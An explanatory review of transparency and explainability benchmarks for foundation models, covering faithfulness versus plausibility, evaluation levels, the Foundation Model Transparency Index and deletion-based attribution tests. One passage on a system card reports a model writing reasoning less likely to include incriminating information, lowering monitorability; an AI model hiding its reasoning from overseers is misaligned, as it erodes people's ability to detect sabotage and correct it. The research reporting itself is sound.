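# Benchmarks of transparency and explainability for foundation models and for specific uses of AI

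## What transparency and explainability benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed test with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers run on several AI systems to compare them. The best-known benchmarks measure capability, such as how many mathematics problems a model solves. Others measure transparency, which is how much outsiders can learn, or inspect for themselves, about how people built, tested and used an AI system. Still others measure explainability, which is how well someone can give the reasons for a particular output in a form that the audience understands. Many of the newer ones concern foundation models, which are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that are trained on broad data and that companies adapt to many uses.

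Suppose a bank builds a loan assistant on another company's foundation model. The assistant reads an applicant's payslips and bank statements, recommends whether to lend, and drafts a letter giving the applicant the reasons.

*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), includes two things under transparency. The first is disclosing that an AI system is in use, what it is for and roughly how it works. The second is the ability of authorised parties to inspect and reconstruct how developers trained and configured the system. In the bank's case, disclosure would tell an applicant that software assessed her, and inspection would let a regulator reconstruct the decision from the bank's logs. The chapter describes explainability as giving an understandable rationale for an output, suited to its context and including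 the key factors behind it. In its example, a fraud detector shows investigators the main factors behind an alert, and gives the merchant a plain account of why it flagged the payment and what to do next. Because these audiences need different explanations, evaluators must decide who an explanation is for before they can score it.

An AI system can be transparent without being explainable, or the reverse. If the developer published every document in its training data, the applicant could in principle read them all and still not know why the assistant refused her, because the refusal results from billions of numbers adjusted during training. Suppose instead that the developer publishes nothing, but the bank uses the model only to copy income, debts and missed payments from the paperwork, then decides using a short points table. The bank can say exactly why it refused her: she has 40 points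 and needs 50. The foundation model is still opaque, so if it misread a payslip, nobody can say why, though the bank can show her the figure it copied.

The word "interpretability" can cause confusion because it has a broad and a narrow sense. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, which makes it nearly a synonym of explainability. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the two words interchangeably. In the narrower sense, an interpretability method explains a model by examining its internal parts. Jacovi and Goldberg also note that the literature has no standard terms, and that some papers use "transparency" for something close to the accuracy of an explanation. A "transparency" score in such a paper does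 not measure what a company discloses.

Doshi-Velez and Kim give mail sorting by postal code as a case where explanations aren't needed, because mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that the system works. They argue that explanations are needed when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system. For example, a bank may want its lending system to be fair but be unable to define fairness in a complete set of rules. Reasons for individual decisions can help the bank notice unfairness that its rules missed. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the reason for one rejected loan a local explanation. A global explanation describes the patterns a model follows in general, and it suits someone looking for bias across thousands of applications.

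### Four things that receive scores

Benchmarks in this field score quite different objects, and a reader who mixes them up will draw the wrong conclusion from a good result.

| What receives the score | A question it would answer about the loan assistant | What a high score leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A company's disclosures | Has the model's developer published where its training data came from? | Why the assistant refused anyone |
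| A model's openness | Can outsiders download the model, study it and change it? | Where the data came from, if the developer released only the model |
| A method of explanation | When the method marks missed payments as decisive, did they drive the refusal? | Whether loan officers or applicants can use the result |
| A deployed application | Can a refused applicant find out why, and what she could change? | How the same foundation model would do in a hospital |

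Stanford HAI reports disclosure using the Foundation Model Transparency Index and openness using a separate Openness Index. The separation makes sense because a developer can release a model for anyone to download but say almost nothing about how it was made, or document a model at length but keep it on its own servers. A bank that buys a model also adds its own instructions, documents and thresholds, which no score for the developer covers.

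### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in two largely unrelated ways. Jacovi and Goldberg call these plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. If the bank's letter cites low income when the assistant based its output on the applicant's postcode, the letter is plausible but unfaithful.

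A system with this fault is easy to build. Jacovi and Goldberg describe developers attaching a separate text generator to a model and training it on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to produce explanations like those a person would give, but nothing in its training ties them to the model's decision. They think the danger is greatest where the explanation itself carries legal weight. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with reasons, and assumes the model based its prediction on those reasons. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome there, because an obviously poor one would at least make the judge suspicious.

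Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality cannot measure its faithfulness. People who need the explanation don't know how the model reasoned, so they can only judge whether it sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same rule to answer keys. If researchers ask people to mark the words that should justify a decision, then score explanations by their overlap with those words, they reward agreement with human expectations, even though a faithful explanation of a bad refusal should look wrong to people.

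Improved decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text and presents them as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights never show what drove the answer.

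So how can anyone test faithfulness? Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rest on three assumptions, usually unstated:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently therefore fails. Where the explanation is itself a rule that can make decisions, researchers can also count how often the rule and the model agree.
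- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If the applicant earns one pound more and the refusal stands, the explanation should barely change.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Researchers can then delete the parts that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the decision changes.

None of these assumptions can be relied on in every case. The first can fail because two loan officers can refuse the same people for different reasons. Contributions are often not independent, since a debt that is harmless on a high income may be decisive on a low one. Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse the assumption that they are. The assumption about similar inputs works better for catching bad explanations than for certifying good ones, because certification would require checking an enormous number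 of inputs. A benchmark that relies on one of these assumptions measures faithfulness only to the extent that the assumption holds for the model under test.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to declaring a method simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it loses information, and a determined search will find an input where the two diverge. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This suits benchmarks, which already produce graded scores, but Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact measure for others to work out. They hold models said to be interpretable by design to the same tests. For example, researchers once treated attention weights as a ready-made explanation, but later work cast doubt on this. Attention weights are the numbers inside a language model that set how strongly each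 word draws on the others.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how close the task is to the real one. The most demanding kind, application-grounded evaluation, has real users do the real task. For the loan assistant, loan officers would see its explanations while deciding applications, and researchers would measure whether the officers catch more errors or discriminate less. Studies in which experts do a shortened version of the task also count. Doshi-Velez and Kim want these studies to include a comparison with explanations written by humans, since a machine's explanations may help, but less than a colleague's would. They regard success at this level as strong evidence because it tests the system on its intended use, though such studies are slow and expensive.

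Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people but gives them a simpler task, so researchers can recruit members of the public instead of trained staff. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking participants to pick the better of two explanations, or to use an input and an explanation to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Participants can also be shown an input, an output and an explanation, and asked what would have to change for the output to change, which is roughly what a refused applicant wants to know. Picking the better explanation measures little besides plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, whereas predicting the output ties the explanation to what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg accept prediction as one way to check whether an explanation matches a model's decisions.

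Functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations with a formula and involves no human participants. For example, researchers might count the factors an explanation cites and prefer three over twelve. This costs little, and anyone can repeat it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the formula tracks something people need, though they also allow it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. Without such experiments, researchers can settle very little with a formula. For instance, Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few input factors with one that uses few typical examples.

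The label "functionally-grounded" has since acquired a second meaning. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language-processing models after training, uses the same three levels but describes functionally-grounded evaluation as a check on how well an explanation reflects the model. This check measures faithfulness, whereas counting the factors in an explanation measures brevity, so two papers can both report a "functionally-grounded" result but measure different properties.

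The survey also found that researchers in its field rarely evaluated explanations on a real application, because such work takes time and the results apply only to that application. To combine such results, Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed a large grid with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. Each cell would record how well a method served people doing that task. With enough cells filled, researchers could identify tasks with similar needs and predict which method would suit a new one. For example, a nurse at a bedside and a moderator of online posts both need to judge one case quickly, so the same explanations might serve both, while a scientist with days to spend on a data set needs a different kind. Each cell requires its own study with people, though, and Doshi-Velez and Kim warned that the grid would be expensive to fill.

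A test at any level can be strong evidence for one property and weak evidence for another. A trial with real loan officers is the best evidence that explanations help loan officers but, as the punctuation example shows, weak evidence that the explanations are true. A bank that must both help its staff and give applicants honest reasons needs to test for both properties.

### What developers report

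Developers have largely settled on a few benchmarks for capability, but not for responsible AI. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven prominent foundation models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, had reported results on nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI, which also covers fairness, privacy and transparency. They had reported 36 of 63 possible results for capability and 5 of 63 for responsible AI. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with reported results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks.

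The nine responsible-AI tests measure things such as social bias, resistance to misuse, factual accuracy and manipulation. None of them scores explanations, so a developer could report all nine results without reporting anything about explainability. According to Stanford HAI, there are no standardised data for tracking progress over time in explainability, fairness or privacy. The chapter therefore cannot show whether foundation models became easier or harder to explain in 2025, although it does show that their developers became less transparent.

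Stanford HAI cautions that empty cells do not prove neglect, because developers run internal tests but seldom publish the results in a comparable form. Standard measures are also hard to design. A fairness measure that works for a hiring tool may not apply to medical diagnosis, and the same is surely true of explanations, since fraud investigators and merchants use them so differently. The gap is not filled by public sites that rank models, which mostly test reasoning, coding, mathematics and image handling.

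The releases of late 2026 have done little to change this, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages, but of the nine responsible-AI tests, only the bias test BBQ has its own section. In some BBQ questions, the text gives no clue to, for example, whether a 78-year-old or a 22-year-old was forgetful, and the right answer is "unknown". Mythos 5.1 correctly answered all the questions of this type and 89.9% of those where the text gives the answer. The card has sections on false statements and on analyses of the model's internals, but none on how well anyone can explain the model's outputs to a user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, has no such section either, though a launch announcement is weak evidence of what a company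 measured.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) relies on test sets that OpenAI built from difficult conversations with its own users. It warns that readers should not generally compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and data have changed. This warning is candid, but it rules out the kind of tracking that Stanford HAI wanted. The card has only one sentence on training data, which says that the data were diverse and that OpenAI filtered them.

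The card does contain something close to a measure of explanation. One chapter covers monitorability, which is roughly how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI found that monitorability had fallen since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. This matters for faithfulness, because written reasoning that omits important information is a poor account of the behaviour that follows. But the chapter is meant for people who watch for sabotage, and a refused applicant could not learn from a good result there whether the reasons in her letter were the real ones.

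Outsiders also cannot easily compare such documents. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, looked at the models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released within about a week of one another that September. They found that the companies often test different things, and that even when two report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, tools or settings.

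## Scoring what developers disclose about their models

System cards are hard to compare because each company decides what goes into its own. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an attempt to fix this. A team of researchers, most of them at Stanford University, scores every developer on the same 100 questions, called indicators, giving one point for each question the developer has publicly answered in enough detail.

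The team launched the index in October 2023 with ten companies. The highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. A second edition followed in May 2024 and a third in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition in detail, and that edition still appears to be the latest a year later. The average score was 37 in the first edition, 58 in the second and about 41 in the third.

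### From 100 questions to a score

Wan and colleagues group the indicators by stage in a model's life. The 34 on inputs cover training data, computing power, environmental impact and money spent. The 30 on the model itself cover its design, abilities and risks, who can get access to it, and how the company released it. The 36 on use cover who uses the model and how much, what the company forbids, and how it handles misuse. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would earn the point, and an example of a good answer. Since every indicator is worth one point, a topic's weight in the total score depends on how many indicators the team wrote for it. Training data has 20 of the 100, for example, and the cost of building the model has one.

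In spring 2025 Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to write a report on their flagship model. Seven agreed, compared with 14 out of 19 a year earlier. The seven were AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One unnamed company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers then used public sources to write reports for six more companies that they thought too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

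A company that writes its own report can earn points by publishing new information in it. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54, and the six others averaged 25. Some of this gap probably reflects real differences in secrecy. Wan and colleagues also compared scores on six indicators where the evidence has to be public anyway, such as terms of use or downloadable model weights (the numbers that training adjusts). On these, the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller, which suggests that the team's method lowers the scores of companies that don't take part.

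People searching public documents also miss things. For the six companies that wrote no report, the team ran an AI agent over the same sources its members had searched. On average, the agent found more information on 13 indicators per company and missed information the team had found on 8. The team checked the agent's findings, since some only looked relevant, and decided all the scores itself.

Two team members then independently scored each company on each indicator, for a total of 1,300 decisions. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138, about 11 per company, by discussion. The team then sent every company its provisional scores and invited a reply. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost 10 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. In the final ranking, Google has 41 points, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, so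 differences in how much effort companies put into their replies could easily have changed the order.

### Overlap between training and test data

Indicator 46, for example, concerns the overlap between the data a developer used to train its model and the data it used to test it. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may be able to answer them from memory, and a high score is then weak evidence of how it will handle new ones.

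To earn the point, a developer must disclose how much its training data overlaps with the test data for every capability test whose results it reports, and explain how it measured the overlap. In the sample answer, an imaginary developer searches for runs of words that appear in both sets of data. It reports an overlap of 1.6% for a coding test and 4% for an information retrieval test.

CRFM, the Stanford centre that houses the index, publishes each company's answers with the scores. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM replies that it did not measure the overlap for its Granite 3 models but will do so in a technical report on Granite 4. The team gave no point for this answer. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the entry is "Not disclosed", which also scores zero. None of the 13 companies earned this point, although 12 published results from capability tests.

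Developers cannot earn half points, so partial disclosure can score the same as none. OpenAI described two schemes that give outsiders free use of its models, including how much credit they can get and how often it reviews applications, but it scored zero because it left out how it selects people and how soon it tells them its decision. OpenAI also scored zero for the basic properties of its o3 model. Its public documentation shows what kinds of input and output o3 handles, but OpenAI does not disclose the model's size or architecture.

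A company can earn points by saying that it does not do something. IBM got one for confirming that it does not work with governments on testing Granite after release. Another indicator covers whether the developer has measured the effect of its safety training. IBM replied that it had not tested the model before that training because the tests don't suit a raw model, and the team accepted this and awarded the point. IBM gave the same reply to the next indicator, on whether outsiders can reproduce the measurement, but scored zero because the rule there allows fewer exceptions. Wan and colleagues list IBM among three companies that disclose how effective their safety measures are, even though IBM had no before-and-after comparison to disclose.

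Developers can also earn points for figures that don't seem to agree. IBM reports that it trained Granite 3.0 8B over 120 days on 768 Nvidia H100 chips, using 832,102 chip-hours. But 768 chips running for 120 days would use about 2.2 million chip-hours. The chips may have been idle for much of the time, or the 120 days may include other work. The scoring notes don't require the figures to agree, and IBM earned both points. Still, readers can spot the mismatch because IBM published the numbers. OpenAI earned no points for disclosures about the computing power behind o3, so readers can't make a similar check for that model.

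### What companies disclosed in 2025

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Writer came second with 72 and AI21 Labs third with 66. Anthropic was fourth with 46, 20 points behind AI21 Labs, followed by Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26). Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Companies disclosed least about inputs, where the average company earned 27% of the points, compared with 46% for the model and 49% for use. Eight of the 13 companies earned none of the five points for describing the training data's size, languages and subject matter, or for letting outsiders examine or recreate it. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although the press has reported licensing deals by several developers. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they used for training and what their models cost to build. IBM's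 cost about $10 million and Writer's cost $7 million to $8 million. According to Wan and colleagues, developers disclose the least about training computing power for the models that probably used the most of it.

Disclosure was also uneven within topics. Twelve companies published results from capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released what outsiders would need to reproduce them. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risks because the results could help someone sue them, whereas good capability results help sell a model.

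Anthropic withheld information on 27 indicators, saying it was proprietary. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. Wan and colleagues accept that copyright lawsuits and competition discourage disclosure, but don't think this explains the results, because companies facing similar pressures behave so differently. For example, IBM earned all 34 points for inputs, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

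I̶BM is not a perfect counterexample, however.

Its flagship cost about $10 million, presumably far less than the largest models, so it may have had fewer valuable secrets to protect. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues think business customers ask more about a model's origins than consumers do, because they take on some of its risks. CRFM has partnerships with IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues disclose, stating that this did not affect the scores.

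### How much of the fall is real?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. But the team had changed the questions and scored a different set of companies.

Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, often making them stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for saying its language model was capable of "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for in the later stages of development. A company could therefore disclose the same information as in 2024 and get a lower score.

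The change in which companies were scored also had a large effect. The four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five that left had averaged over 60 in 2024, judging by the published averages. Comparing the nine companies that the team scored in both years is fairer. Wan and colleagues give the scores for eight of them, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that AI21 Labs' score fell by less than 10 points.

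| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | IBM |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Writer |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Amazon |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Google |
| AI21 Labs | 67 to 75 | 66 | −1 to −9 | AI21 Labs |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Meta |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |

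These nine companies' scores fell by an average of 5 or 6 points, about a third of the 17-point headline drop, so most of that drop comes from the change in which companies the team scored. Among the seven that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fall was only 1 or 2 points. This may understate the decline, because a company that stops writing reports may also be becoming more secretive.

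The averages also obscure large changes in individual companies' scores. IBM and Writer rose sharply under the harder questions, while Meta lost almost half its points and Mistral lost two-thirds.

The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that used to answer a question and then stopped. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

- AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2025 it gave no figure. It also stopped reporting its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions.
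- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- Meta gave both the type and the number of chips it had used for its earlier model, but only the type and the total hours for Llama 4. It published no technical report for Llama 4 at all.

Mistral lost the point for open weights partly because the team scored a different model each year. Anyone could download the model scored in 2024, but Mistral kept the weights of the one scored in 2025 private.

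Wan and colleagues give examples of withdrawn answers but no overall count for the nine unchanged indicators, which would have been the best test. Their evidence reasonably supports the conclusion that Meta and OpenAI became more secretive about their flagship models. It is much less clear that the industry as a whole did, and the 17-point figure is not good evidence of it.

The rise between 2023 and 2024 also needs careful interpretation, because the team changed how it collected information. In 2023 it searched for public information itself, and in 2024 it asked companies to write reports. Companies used these reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The reports mark which answers were new. For example, Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) gives the size of IBM's training data as 2.5 trillion tokens and notes that this was already public. The public gained from the new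 answers, but the companies gave them because the team asked.

Six companies appear in all three editions. Their average score rose from about 36 to about 53, then fell to 43. Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places among the six in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025.

Scores might be different in a fourth edition because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Regulators could impose penalties under these rules from August 2026. Wan and colleagues matched their data indicators to the EU's template and expected scores to rise as a result.

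### Access to a model's reasoning

None of the 100 indicators concerns how well anyone can explain a model's outputs. The closest is indicator 87, which covers "intermediate tokens", the text a model generates before its final answer, such as written reasoning. A developer earns the point if users can see this text or a summary of it. IBM earned it because users of its recent Granite models can display the model's reasoning.

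But a developer can apparently earn the point by explaining why it hides the reasoning. The notes call for a justification in that case, and the sample answer describes a company that withholds most of its model's reasoning so that others can't use it to train a copy. So the point doesn't guarantee that users can see any reasoning. The indicator also doesn't test whether any reasoning shown is faithful.

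### The EleutherAI critique

EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, strongly criticized the first edition. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), Nathan Lambert and three co-authors argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product rather than transparency. Many of the questions were about topics such as terms of service, appeals by banned users, and warnings about possible harms. Lambert and his co-authors thought these questions were reasonable for a company that sells access to a model, but irrelevant to researchers who release one for anyone to download. They compared giving credit for warnings about harms to calling a gun company more transparent because it hands out leaflets about firearm injuries.

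Their main example was OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 48 in 2023. OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made GPT-4, yet the model earned half the points available for methods and basic facts. EleutherAI thought that an index designed for researchers would have given GPT-4 zero.

EleutherAI also objected to how little the index rewarded developers for releasing the model itself. By its count, open weights and access to training data were together worth 3 points out of 100. The index team replied that a developer could earn points on six indicators by releasing weights. EleutherAI checked and found that GPT-4 had earned five of those six without releasing them. I find EleutherAI's answer convincing here

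, because points that a closed model can also earn are no reward for openness.

The third complaint was that companies could game the score. At least one company had satisfied 82 of the indicators, and others could copy those practices. EleutherAI predicted that large companies would hire people to write documents that satisfied each indicator without revealing much, while small research groups couldn't afford to.

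Finally, EleutherAI disputed the score of BLOOM-Z, an open model from a research collaboration called BigScience. The index team had marked it down for not saying who owned the computers used for training, although this was in the paper linked from its documentation, and for not stating which users and behaviours were allowed, although its licence covered this. EleutherAI also argued that more than ten questions made no sense for a research model, such as those on user data that nobody was collecting. The index team replied that it would award points if a developer stated that it did not store or sell user data. EleutherAI thought it unfair to expect researchers to deny in advance everything that someone might ask about.

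EleutherAI's own scoring gave BLOOM-Z 85%, when no company had officially scored above 54%. The authors acknowledged that they were not neutral, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. But the complaint about missed documents looks stronger after the 2025 edition, in which an AI agent found information that the team had overlooked for every company it searched.

The 2025 edition deals with some of these objections. Lambert was one of the outside reviewers of the new indicators. EleutherAI had complained that developers who rent computers may be unable to find out how much energy they used. Those developers can now earn the point by saying what they don't know and who does. EleutherAI had also asked how much scores changed after companies replied, and Wan and colleagues now report this. To earn points for reproducible tests, developers must now release the code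 and prompts. The team leaves out universities and non-profits on the grounds that they work differently from companies, so research groups without customers aren't asked about them.

Openness counts for no more in the 2025 edition than it did before. Developers get one point for releasing a model's weights and one for giving a third party access to the training data, so the total has fallen from three points to two. They get another point for releasing code to train and run the model.

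The evidence on whether companies game the index is mixed. Wan and colleagues observe that almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the sample answers, and IBM now advertises its result in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. But many of those answers contain real information. IBM's estimate that training used 757 megawatt-hours includes the chip-hours, power draw and overhead, so anyone can redo the calculation. If companies game the index by publishing figures like these, the public still benefits. Giving companies points for explaining why they didn't measure something is harder to defend.

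### Openness as a separate measure

Wan and colleagues also treat openness as separate from transparency, though the two tend to go together. In 2025 the five companies whose flagship models anyone could download averaged 50, and the eight closed developers averaged 35. Among the five, however, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 80, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30, below the average for closed developers.

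Other instruments score the openness of individual models. They include the Openness Index, from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the Model Openness Framework, which Matt White and colleagues proposed in 2024. The framework sorts models into three classes according to which components their developers release under suitable licences. The lowest class requires the final weights and basic documentation, and the highest also requires the training data and the code. A research group with no customers can reach the top class, but the Transparency Index would not score it.

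The two approaches can give very different results for the same company. Writer came second in the Transparency Index with 72 points, but it does not release the weights of its flagship model, Palmyra X5, so that model could not qualify for even the lowest class of the framework. Alibaba scored only 26 in the index, but anyone can download Qwen 3, which meets the framework's most basic requirement.

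A bank that wants to examine a model's internals or test it on its own computers would be better off with Qwen 3, but it will learn more from Writer if it wants to know what the model cost to train or how much energy the training used.

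## Scoring explanations by removing parts of the input

A bank that downloads Qwen 3 can calculate which parts of an applicant's file influenced a refusal. The usual method is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. The parts are usually words in a text, and pixels or patches in an image. Software often displays the scores as a heat map, with the strongest colour on the most influential parts. Different attribution methods can give very different scores for the same decision, so researchers need a way to tell which to believe.

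### How attribution methods work

Gradient methods use the model's internals. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one part of the input changes very slightly. If making a pixel a little brighter would sharply raise a classifier's confidence that a photo shows a goldfish, that pixel gets a high score. But a model may already be so confident that no small change matters, even where the evidence was decisive. A method called Integrated Gradients tries to avoid this problem by starting from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, and moving towards the real image in small steps. The formula that Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, use for it amounts to:

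score of part i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for part i between b and x

Here xᵢ is the part's value in the real input and bᵢ is its value in the baseline. Another method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the gradients.

Perturbation methods change the input and record what happens to the output, so they also work on models whose internals are secret. LIME makes many copies of a text with different words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula with a weight for each word. These weights are the explanation, but Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Transparent AI* that they may not add up to the model's output. SHAP avoids this by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Suppose a model's confidence in refusing a loan is 0.10 with no information, 0.50 given only the missed payments, 0.30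 given only the low income, and 0.90 given both. The missed payments add 0.40 if they come first and 0.60 if they come second, so their score is the average, 0.50. Low income gets 0.30, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 0.80. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts, and an input with 30 parts has over a billion, so in practice software has to estimate the scores. Palikhe and colleagues add that it is unclear how best to represent a missing part, and tests of explanations have the same problem.

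### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

If missed payments drove a refusal, deleting them should make the model less confident in refusing. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a benchmark for text models around this idea. It has seven data sets, covering tasks such as judging film reviews, checking claims against sources and reading reports of medical trials. People have marked the passages that support each answer, so ERASER can score an explanation's agreement with human judgement. It scores faithfulness separately, with two formulas:

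comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here m(x) is the model's confidence in its original answer given the full text x, and r is the set of words that the explanation highlights.

Suppose the loan assistant's confidence in refusing is 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 without the highlighted words, and 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence depended on the highlighted words. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means those words alone almost reproduce the original confidence. The direction can differ between papers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the model's answer stays the same when it is given only the highlighted words, so a high sufficiency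 score is good in that paper.

An explanation can score well on one formula and badly on the other without being wrong. Suppose an applicant has a very low income and a record of missed payments, and either would be enough for a refusal. An explanation that highlights only the missed payments will have excellent sufficiency. Its comprehensiveness will be close to zero, because the model still refuses on the basis of income once the missed payments are removed. The parts do not contribute independently here, and Jacovi and Goldberg declined to endorse the assumption that they do.

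The scores also depend on how many words count as highlighted. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. In their comparison, LIME had higher comprehensiveness than attention weights on all seven data sets, while attention agreed better with the human markings on five. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random ordering of the words. A method can therefore match human markings better but be worse at finding the words that affect the model. However, LIME has an advantage in this test because it also works by deleting words and observing how the output changes.

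### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, many researchers use two scores that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the highest-scoring, and plots the model's confidence as they disappear. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first. The score is the area under each curve, which is roughly the average confidence along the way:

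deletion = average of f(x without its top s pixels), for s = 1 to S

insertion = average of f(blank image plus the top s pixels), for s = 1 to S

Here f is the confidence in the original answer and S is the number of pixels tested. Both scores run from 0 to 1. A good explanation has a low deletion score, because confidence drops early, and a high insertion score, because confidence recovers early. S usually includes every pixel in the image, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, so their scores are not comparable.

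Petsiuk and colleagues kept human judgement out of the test because a correct heat map can look wrong to people. For example, it might highlight the road beneath a car if the classifier used the road to recognise the car.

The choice of what replaces removed pixels affects the scores. If the insertion test adds an oval patch to a plain background, the classifier may mistake it for a balloon, so Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred image instead. For deletion they use plain grey, because a good classifier can often guess what was in a small blurred patch. The two tests can also favour different methods, because sharp heat maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion, according to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022).

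Researchers still use such curves for language models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces the sentences of a prompt with the marker that normally ends a text, starting with the most important sentence. In tests with versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 on two data sets, its new method beat the existing ones in all 40 comparisons.

### Damage to the input

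All these tests have the same serious flaw. Models are trained on whole texts and images, so a text with words removed is unlike anything in their training data. The model's confidence may fall because the missing words were important, or just because the remaining text is broken.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, correctly labelled 76.68% of test images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained the same kind of model from scratch on images damaged in this way, and it reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed. About 63 points of the 76-point fall occurred because the first model had not been trained on damaged images.

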